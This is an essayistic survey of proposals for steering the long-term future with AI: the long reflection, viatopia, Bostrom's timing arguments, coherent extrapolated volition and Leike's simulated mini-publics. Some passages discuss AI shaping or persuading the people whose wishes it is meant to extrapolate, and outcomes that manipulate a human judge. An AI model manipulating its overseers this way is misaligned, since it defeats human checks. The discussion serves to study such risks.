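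The case for waiting depends on how much people would learn and on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose that a civilisation must pick one of two plans for the distant galaxies. One would lead to a future worth 1 and the other to one worth 0.1, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.55. If a century of study would let people identify the better plan 80 per cent of the time, choosing then would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so waiting is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. But if people would be no wiser after a century, even a small added risk makes waiting a mistake.

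### Three versions

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity reach "existential security", then hold a long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. Ord describes existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). The risk has to stay low because small risks accumulate. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each century would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

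*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces early interviews in which MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people, with far more intelligence and better technology than we have, debating for 10,000 years what is of value. They would not settle other stars until they had finished. He compares this, for a civilisation that might last billions of years, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. He has also suggested a million years, while Ord has written of "centuries (or more)". These figures are best read as estimates of how long it would be worth waiting if necessary, since nobody knows how long the thinking would take.

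Owen Cotton-Barratt's version of this view does not require a separate period of reflection. A near-best future requires many correct decisions, and a civilisation is very unlikely to get them all right by luck. If things go extremely well, it will probably be because some process was making good decisions systematically. Cotton-Barratt calls this *good reflective governance*. He thinks it would be a basin of attraction, a state that a system tends to stay in once it has entered, because wise decision-makers would take care to hand power to successors at least as wise as themselves. Extinction is also a basin, since it is irreversible.

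Cotton-Barratt doesn't think anyone should try to enter this basin yet. People can make specific plans for perhaps the next twenty years and can foresee the effects of their actions for perhaps a thousand years at most, unless those effects are unusually persistent. Good reflective governance is a goal for the time in between, because we don't yet know what it requires. A society that committed too early might end up under a thoughtful dictatorship that had missed what is valuable and would never discover its mistake. For now, Cotton-Barratt would try to make society more truthful, cooperative and sincere, and study what this kind of governance might look like.

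In January 2026, MacAskill argued for aiming at *viatopia*, any intermediate state that puts society on course for a near-best future. Candidates include a long reflection and a world of many communities that people are free to leave. MacAskill no longer wants to require a long wait, because superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might be over quickly. Viatopia is the most general of the three ideas, since it specifies how good a society's prospects must be but leaves open what its people are doing.

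### Measuring a viatopia

MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 0.5 on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a guaranteed best feasible future is worth 1. The table applies this definition to three invented societies.

| Society | Chance of a future worth 0.95 | Chance of a future worth 0.1 | Chance of extinction | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
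| Careful | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.61 | Yes |
| Contented | 5% | 94% | 1% | 0.14 | No |
| Reckless | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.52 | Yes |

The contented society is the safest of the three, and its members might see nothing wrong with it. But it is far from being a viatopia, because it will almost certainly settle for a middling future. The reckless society qualifies as a viatopia despite a 45 per cent chance of extinction, which is an odd result for a view meant to put safety first.

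MacAskill gives an alternative definition for people who don't think value comes in exact amounts. It requires a viatopia to have a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The reckless society would fail because its 55 per cent chance of a near-best future is not very high. If Forethought's illustrative figures are right, our own society has an expected value of 0.08, about a sixth of the threshold, so it fails both tests.

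People who care how a future comes about can also accept the definition. MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so they can hold that no future is near-best if a dictator, however benevolent, seized power to create it.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, so MacAskill also suggests what to look for. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. By analogy, *societal primary goods* would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill provisionally lists material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

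He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. Such a society would keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates would let better arguments win over time, and its decisions would help people get as much of what they value as possible. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

The analogy with Rawls is imperfect because extra wealth rarely stops a person from reaching their goals, but new technology can give a society ways to destroy itself, and the coordination that prevents a war could also help a world government suppress dissent. Stability can also conflict with keeping many futures possible, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are already a partial lock-in.

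David Mathers, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, planning for viatopia may be useless or even harmful. Perhaps the best answer is that viatopia requires less detail. In describing his ideal city, Plato had to decide who should have children with whom, while someone who wants to lower the risk of war can leave nearly everything about daily life open. A list of helpful conditions can also be useful even if it contains a mistake.

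But Mathers also notices that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, which seems obviously worth avoiding. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an earlier essay from the same research group, Forethought, listed preventing autocracy first among its ways to keep options open. If a later list can leave out something so important, viatopia may be harder to describe than it seemed.

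### The price of waiting

Total utilitarians seem to have a very strong reason to settle space quickly. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from an estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer every second. With simulated minds, the loss would be around 10²⁹ lives a second.

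Yet Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of their resources. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Suppose the resources last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate. Ten million years is then 1 per cent of the total, and delaying 10,000 years to reflect would lose only one part in 100,000. If reflection raised the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 11 per cent of the best feasible value, it would be worth a delay of up to about 90 million years.

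This reasoning leaves out who gets the benefits. On a *person-affecting* view, only benefits and harms to particular people count, and creating new people carries no weight. Such a view can't justify a wait of 10 million years, because everyone alive today would be long dead by the end of it. Bostrom discussed this exception in 2003 and examines it at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

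About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, which superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

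(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The figure of 97 per cent, which is not a recommendation, compares launching now with never launching and treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His more detailed models account for this reluctance and let the risk fall as safety research continues. In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

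Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after developers build a system capable of AGI, when researchers can study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. People who are old, sick or poor generally do better with an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait.

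Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. His position seems fair, because at today's rate more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and a view that gave their deaths no weight would be hard to defend.

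However, delaying superintelligence is different from delaying the permanent choices that people might make with it. In MacAskill's long reflection, society already has vast intelligence and advanced technology, so its members could have the new medicine too. They would postpone things like settling other galaxies, and that delay would do very little harm to people alive today. Some of those people might live to see the reflection end.

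Bostrom's later argument is more of a problem for those who also want to slow AI itself. Forethought suggests slowing it during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, so that people have time to understand what is happening. The deaths would then count against waiting. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. AI work might move into military programmes or to less cautious countries, enforcement might push the world towards totalitarianism, and a short moratorium might become a permanent ban.

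### Whether safety can come first

The long reflection requires humanity to become safe before it makes any momentous choices. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that this order is possible. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Giving people the intelligence and lifespans for such a long debate might mean changing human nature. These are the kinds of decisions that people were supposed to postpone. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the "central paradox" of the idea. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a similar objection, that it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as distinct stages.

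Making the necessary choices less permanent could ease the problem. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. The period might be 20 years or, if AI greatly speeds up events, the time it takes to perform a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more recent precedent. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

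Forethought would like similar arrangements for the rights of AI systems and the use of space, although it warns that it hasn't examined its proposals deeply and that some may be harmful. A world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would be much harder to dissolve than a satellite agreement. Some changes can't expire. For example, digital minds would still exist after a law about them lapsed.

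An intermediate state will probably rule out some futures, and its supporters can only try to keep the best ones available. This is a serious problem for a long reflection that is supposed to leave every important question open. It matters less for viatopia, because a society can lose many options and still have an expected value above 0.5.

Stocker also doubts that people would keep an agreement to wait, because the first group to settle the galaxy might gain an enormous advantage. If everyone expects somebody to defect, the agreement is worth little to anyone, and defecting becomes even more attractive. Stocker fears that only authoritarian institutions could prevent defection. Forethought suggests acting before the race begins, for example by adding a clause to new space laws that makes any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might meet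 little resistance today because hardly any officials expect rapid expansion into space, though for the same reason few of them take the subject seriously.

Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, warns against relying on later generations to discover and correct our moral mistakes. If preventing suffering turns out to matter most, careful and compassionate people who control the future can act on that discovery, but the worst outcomes were already unlikely with such people in control. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control. Supporters of viatopia can largely agree, since they want to influence who makes the decisions and how. Still, Gloor's argument is a good reason to work against some terrible outcomes before anyone has finished reflecting.

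### Stagnation and the problem of stopping

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that practically irreversible change happens all the time, as many small choices by different people add up over a few decades. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called "world government". People would also get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as proper. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might continue forever.

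A defender can reply that the rules need not be so strict. People could forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allow those that are very hard to reverse as long as a search for the truth still guided society. Hanson answers that whether a change can be reversed depends on how much money and coordination people devote to reversing it. With enough of both, they could perhaps undo anything short of extinction, so the proposed rule might forbid almost nothing.

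Someone would have to decide what to prohibit before the final choice is made, but the prohibitions could be narrow. Expeditions to other stars would be few, large and easy to notice, so governments might be able to stop them without controlling ordinary life. Digital minds would be harder to restrict, because many people could create them and they might transform society within a few years. Hanson's warning about world government applies much more strongly to restrictions on digital minds.

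It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection is finished. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that this may require "godlike oversight" or institutions that nobody knows how to build. In principle, people should stop when further thought is no longer likely to improve the decision enough to justify the wait, but those who like the current answer will tend to think that point has come sooner than those who dislike it. A minority can prolong the reflection if ending it requires a broad consensus, or cut it short if continuing it requires one, as it might under a law that expires. The voting rule would therefore affect which future is chosen as well as when.

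A reader of MacAskill's newsletter suggests that society remain a viatopia "all the way down", always open to a better answer, even eons from now, so that nobody would have to declare the debate over. But if leaving a question about distant galaxies open meant never using them, the result would resemble Stein-Perlman's Earthly Utopia. Cotton-Barratt's version could avoid this, since people could settle some questions and act on the answers while continuing to reflect on new ones as they arise.

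### Whether people would reflect well

In another comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai doubts that people know how to reflect on their values at all. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, though a viatopia is supposed to let the better ones win. Dai thinks the vast majority lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI will probably make this worse or not improve it enough. Dai also argues that moral views are partly a way of competing for status, which people seldom discuss because admitting it would lower their own status.

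Dai thinks the solution would take a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how philosophy should proceed. Someone would have to find the right way to reflect, then explain it so convincingly that everyone agreed.

If Dai is right, an 80 per cent chance of identifying the better plan for the galaxies is far too high. A debate that rewarded confident or fashionable answers might do worse than a coin toss. With a 40 per cent chance of choosing correctly, waiting would be worth 0.46, less than the 0.55 from choosing at once.

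Defenders can reply that people who choose now have the same weaknesses, and have less time and less information. They can also question whether everyone has to agree on a method first, since scientists have learned a great deal without agreeing on a theory of scientific method. But experiments can settle many scientific disputes, and moral philosophy has nothing as decisive. Cotton-Barratt suspects that a fairly wide range of starting points would lead to good reflective governance, but admits that this is an intuition.

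A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that people may reason well only under competitive pressure. On this account, our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid it. A peaceful world devoted to reflection might lose the pressure that used to put societies with bad ideas at a disadvantage. Stocker similarly doubts that philosophers do their best work in isolation, and adds that they might defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery. Rival communities could perhaps keep up some pressure without going to war, though popular ideas might then spread more easily than true ones.

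AI could make the long reflection much faster. Stocker cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform about a million times as many operations in one second as all human brains have performed in history. If moral philosophy were just a matter of computation, which Stocker doubts, the reflection might take a few days. That would remove much of the worry about races and stagnation, but people would have little time to check the computer's conclusions.

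MacAskill is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths, but in one of the interviews MichaelA reproduces, he said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted the systems to offer arguments, and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience, while humans made the judgements. He thought that if people ever handed over those judgements, they should do it gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

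## The view that AI should work out what people would want on reflection

Some people would hand AI much of the moral thinking that MacAskill wanted to keep for humans. Developers would specify a process for finding the goal, rather than describing a good future themselves or waiting for a long debate to end. A superintelligence would then carry out the process and act on the result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. If we may be badly wrong about what is good, and the AI will be much better at working things out than we are, it makes sense to leave as much of the question to the AI as possible.

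An instruction to find out what is good is too vague to implement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to make it precise. It proposes that the AI act on the wishes people would share if they were wiser and better informed.

### From a request to a volition

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. He would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's *volition*, as distinct from his actual decision.

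The AI would extrapolate the volition of every living human. It would model each person's mind in as much detail as needed and predict how the person's wishes would change if they were improved in several ways. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

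Becoming more like the person one wishes to be is a bigger change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI would also ignore any desire that Fred would not want it to count. Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because someone who developed alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humanity wants. The AI would therefore have to predict how people would influence one another.

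These predictions will often be unclear. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for unpredictability and *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are today. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some of his other volitions, and he might never understand a few of them.

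### Strong agreement to act, less to forbid

The AI would then look for *coherence*, meaning strong, clear agreement among many people's volitions without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, Yudkowsky says, a mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

He gives no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people alive, and the AI is deciding whether to offer everyone a treatment that stops ageing. Ben opposes it today because he expects overcrowding and famine. There would actually be plenty of food, and the AI predicts that Ben would want the treatment if he knew this. Chloe thinks that death gives life meaning, but she would be furious if her children died of old age, so her opposition is muddled. The AI multiplies the strength of each wish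 by its clarity.

| Person | View today | Extrapolated view | Strength | Clarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | For | 8 | 1 | +8 |
| Ben | Against | For | 6 | 1 | +6 |
| Chloe | Against | Against | 5 | 0.4 | −2 |

The total is +12. If the AI needs at least +10 to act, it offers the treatment, because two of the wishes cohere and the third is too muddled to cancel them. If Chloe's opposition were perfectly clear, the total would be only +9 and the AI would do nothing. It would also do nothing if it counted Ben's wish at a third of its strength because he would change his mind only after decades of education. The total would then be +8.

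Now suppose someone proposes making the treatment compulsory. Ana and Ben are mildly in favour, at +2 each, but Chloe is clearly and strongly against it, at −9. The total is −5. If −3 is enough for a veto, the AI prevents it even though two of the three people favour it.

The two thresholds differ because steering towards one narrow outcome closes off far more futures than preventing one does. Also, the more remote our future selves are from us, the less weight their wishes carry, and a "yes" loses weight faster than a "no". For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI should fill our lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably should stop us from destroying all the cheesecakes.

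Yudkowsky already had doubts about these rules when he published them. He intended the process as an *initial dynamic*, used mainly to find out what people would want to replace it with, whether that is a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. If every change required near-unanimity, the programmers' first design might be almost impossible to replace. He therefore thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole process, which would weaken the protection Chloe gets from her veto.

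If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the failure was visible and harmless. Yudkowsky also considers a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. The programmers could stop the project but not adjust the result to their liking.

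### Asking for what is right

Bostrom compares this proposal with a simpler one, *moral rightness*, in which the AI would work out what is morally right and do it. Nobody would have to decide whose wishes count or how to combine them, and the AI could still do well if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be bad. But there may be no fact about what is morally right, and if there is one, people may hate the result. If the right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible, for example, the AI might take us apart and use our atoms for something that feels more pleasure than we do.

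Bostrom's other alternative, *moral permissibility*, is meant to avoid this. The AI would choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer, and it would shut down if this instruction turned out to have no clear meaning. People could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to blissful machines, if morality allows a slightly less than perfect outcome. On a strict utilitarian view it doesn't, because only the best action is permissible, so the two alternatives would give the same answer.

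Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI needs a separate instruction to follow moral truth. If some moral argument is so compelling that anyone with an open mind must accept it, then people who knew more and thought faster would accept it. This is a good reply to those who expect reason to lead everyone to the truth, but a weaker one to those who think a wise and well-informed person could still be wicked.

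### The case for not writing the values ourselves

The main argument for coherent extrapolated volition is that people in the past would have made terrible choices. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. To avoid this, the Greeks would have needed a method that could reach conclusions they rejected, and we presumably need one too. If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a longer list of values would not have helped them.

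People who disagree about an answer may also agree on a method for finding it. Suppose two scientists make very different estimates of the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would object to a compromise. But they could both accept an AI that used the evidence to work out the mass for itself.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper applies this idea to enemies by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. The best advice he might take is to trust a wiser version of himself and include everyone in the world. If that is the best advice they can give someone they consider deeply mistaken, they should follow it themselves,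 since they may be mistaken too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns this into advice for developers in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He expects that a small group may have to use advanced AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it, which would give the group enormous power over the future. Soares thinks it would be wrong to use that power to impose the group's own moral opinions, or even those of everyone alive today. He says the group should end the immediate danger, then pass the larger question to some process that leaves room for moral growth. In his view, refusing to act would not free the group of responsibility, because the world might then end.

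Soares is fairly optimistic about the second step. Once the danger is over, people can take their time, and most would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals. Soares also guesses that it would make little difference whether an AI extrapolated Soares alone or all of humanity, because an extrapolated Soares would choose to include everyone else.

A commenter replies that there is no neutral process to hand the future to. People's values can develop in many directions, like railway lines that share a track up to a station and then separate, and nothing about the shared track determines which line is the correct continuation. Anyone who picks a method for extrapolating values is therefore relying on their own. The commenter thinks this is fine as long as developers admit it. Yudkowsky had already conceded much the same point in 2004, writing that "The decision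 to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Soares's argument is a strong one against programming in today's morality, but the values of developers who follow it will still have some influence on the result.

### Many idealised selves

The idea behind such methods is that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and ethics, finds this idea attractive but doubts that there is one correct way to idealise anybody.

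Nobody can check whether idealisation has preserved a person's true values if those values are defined as whatever it produces. If a robot's software contained an instruction to maximise paperclips, engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the instruction was still there. But people's values aren't written down anywhere, and idealisation is supposed to produce coherent values from their tangled desires, habits and principles.

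Carlsmith imagines meeting "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. The machines probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have turned into an alien whose opinion no longer matters.

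More ordinary changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might regard this change as brainwashing before reading the novel, but would regard it as insight afterwards. Even if the idealised self has read everything, the order of reading might matter, because someone who read the novel first could end up with different values from someone who read it last.

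If we let people choose how they would like to be idealised, they may be undecided or choose badly. Asking instead what they would choose after being idealised is circular. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this circularity by proceeding in rounds. The AI would predict what a person would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then what that wiser version of them would count as wisdom, and so on. This process has a definite starting point, but Carlsmith worries that it has no natural stopping point. Even if ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might still find a mistake.

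Carlsmith thinks idealisation still has some use. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes even if the versions disagreed about much else. He would treat these versions as advisers and accept that he still has to choose which to trust.

Coherent extrapolated volition can accommodate some of this disagreement. In Arbital's example, people's extrapolated volitions agree that an AI shouldn't turn everyone into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the disaster and leave the toppings alone. Many choices among futures in which humanity survives are harder to leave alone. If people's volitions disagreed about whether anyone may own a digital mind, an AI that stayed out would in effect leave the decision to the first people to create one. The proposal gives its clearest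 guidance about catastrophes, which most people already want to avoid, and how much it can add depends on whether people's idealised values converge.

### Whose minds count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, including infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. He would leave out animals, partly because their extrapolated preferences might be very strange. Even a small minority who cared strongly about animals could still protect them, since few others would strongly want to harm them. He would also leave out the dead, although the living could decide to include them. He wants the boundary to be simple enough that people would accept it without fighting over it.

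A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that everyone would accept equal votes. A rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count every human who has ever lived. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best able to build the AI or block it. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. This would be less fair, so the weights that best avoid conflict may not be the fairest ones.

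It is also possible that most people are selfish even on reflection. Suppose 90 per cent would happily live in a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The victims would have no vote because they would not exist yet. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted this risk because he didn't trust himself to write a bill of rights. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

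The Arbital article suggests a further safeguard. After extrapolating everyone's volition, the AI would separately extrapolate the volitions of the people who had contributed to the project, and these extrapolated contributors would approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This arrangement might make future digital minds safer, but it would also give the AI's builders a veto that nobody else had, and therefore more influence over the outcome.

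### One AI for each person

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a decentralised version of this view, in which the AI works out what each individual would want on reflection, and the results are then reconciled through compromise or bargaining. This version doesn't require humanity's wishes to cohere, but the AI must still extrapolate each person's preferences without distorting them.

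Yudkowsky rejected a system based on individual volitions as a starting point. A collective process could later decide to give each person their own extrapolation, but he saw no way back from an individual process to a collective one. The programmers of an individual system would have to get the rules for how people interact exactly right on the first try. They would also have to decide how to handle infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, and a faithful extrapolation of the baby's own desires might produce a very strange mind. Parents would object, but their wishes about the baby would not count in a strictly individual system.

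Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, offered a more practical approach in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He wanted language models to imitate a mini-public, a small random sample of citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. Developers would first collect questions that involve values, such as how a chatbot should talk about abortion. They would pay people from many backgrounds to deliberate about these questions with help from AI assistants, and record the discussions. Each participant would also write a page or two about their upbringing, politics and formative experiences. The developers would then train a language model to predict what a person with a given background would say. For each new question, copies of the model given different backgrounds would debate it, and the system would combine their views into an answer.

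Leike proposes simulating people because a real mini-public can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI developers have millions of small questions to settle. A user who objected to a chatbot's answer could press a button to start a simulated debate, read all of it and join in. Developers could test the system by checking whether it reached the same decisions as real mini-publics.

The result would depend heavily on how the system combined the views. Simple voting tends to ignore minorities with strong opinions. In quadratic voting, people can cast several votes on a question they care about, but three votes use nine times as many credits as one. In real life, people might secretly trade votes, but developers could prevent this in a simulation. Leike also mentions that, under any voting rule, models might reproduce stereotypes, most people would never take part, and nobody would be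 accountable for a bad decision.

Leike presents this as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it leaves out most of the extrapolation. The model would represent people's present values, and developers would record new debates when real people changed their minds. This limits moral progress to human speed but avoids galaxy Joe. In the long run, Leike would replace each simulated person with a much cleverer AI closely aligned with them. That would bring back the problem of idealisation because, as Leike notes, people's values tend to change as they become better educated.

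*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because participation is valuable in itself and people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures. Leike largely agrees, and wants the simulation to supplement real deliberation, not replace it. But a cheap simulation that takes minutes could gradually replace a slow and expensive public process even if nobody intended it to.

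### Checking the answer

A Last Judge might find it hard to recognize a good future. Yudkowsky points out that most Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000. Even many abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected a future much better than their own time. Similarly, the ancient Greeks might have built a perfectly good system and then cancelled it because the result had too few glorious deaths.

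If nobody looks at the outcome, however, a programming error could destroy the world. Arbital describes this as a trade-off, because looking adds safety but also tempts people to override any result they dislike. It suggests letting one person see the outcome and send back only a yes or no, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else. Even this may not be safe, since the simulated future could contain things that manipulate whoever looks at it, much like Armstrong's siren worlds.

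Repeated attempts don't solve the problem. Yudkowsky would limit the programmers to about three tries, because with many more they could gradually select the future they personally preferred. If a project needed a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden from the judge. The judge is most useful for catching crude errors, such as a universe of paperclips. A result that is right for reasons no present human can understand would look much the same to the judge as one that is subtly wrong.

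The predictions also raise an ethical problem, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky wanted to forbid conscious simulations, but worried that forbidding them could bias the result, especially on the question of which simulations are conscious.

An AI may also change the preferences it is supposed to discover. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that people who discussed policy issues with an AI tended to change their views in the same direction as people who discussed them in deliberative polls, where members of the public learn about an issue and debate it. A control group showed no such pattern. This is encouraging if deliberative polls lead to better opinions, but it also shows that conversations with AI can change people's views. By the time a superintelligence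 extrapolated humanity's wishes, earlier systems might have been shaping those wishes for years.

The danger is greater if developers judge an extrapolation by whether people accept it. An AI could then succeed by predicting what people would come to believe or by persuading them to believe what it had predicted. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the AI from arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, because he feared they would stop developing their own philosophies. He asked for "a real CEV that will shut up and help." Keeping the AI silent might protect people from persuasion, but they would find it harder to notice if the AI had misunderstood them.

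### A goal for a later AI

The proposal's supporters don't recommend using it for the first very powerful systems. According to Arbital, the first should be a "Task AGI", which would carry out limited jobs and help end the immediate danger. The members of a project could agree in advance to try coherent extrapolated volition with their second AI. Getting the proposal right on the first attempt seems unlikely, because it requires a system that acts on its own without a fixed end point, and even phrases like "know more" are hard to define without making value judgements.

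Leike is similarly cautious about the simpler version, and warns against relying too much on simulated democracy for important decisions. Yudkowsky has become more doubtful still. In 2023, after a reader found a dangerous flaw in one way of combining people's volitions, he wrote in a note added to the Arbital article that the proposal "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing". By "baseline humans" he meant people with today's level of intelligence, even with a long time to think. A project that had solved the problem of steering would therefore still need some other way to make its first large decisions.

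## The view that the future should be divided among different values

Coherent extrapolated volition gives an AI little to act on where people's considered wishes conflict. Pluralists think this matters less than it seems, because people who disagree about the best future could each have part of it. Some appeal to liberty, arguing that nobody, however wise, has the right to impose an ideal on others. Others argue that there is so much to share that rival groups can bargain and each get nearly everything they want.

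### A framework for many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick lists several dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and says he thinks no one kind of society could be best for all of them. He argues that utopia should instead be a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of many kinds.

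Nozick reaches this idea through a thought experiment. Anyone can create a world by imagining it, but everyone in that world can also imagine another and move there. A king who imagines a world full of subjects will soon be alone, because they will leave for worlds without him. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in, so nobody can take much more from the others than they gain from having that person there.

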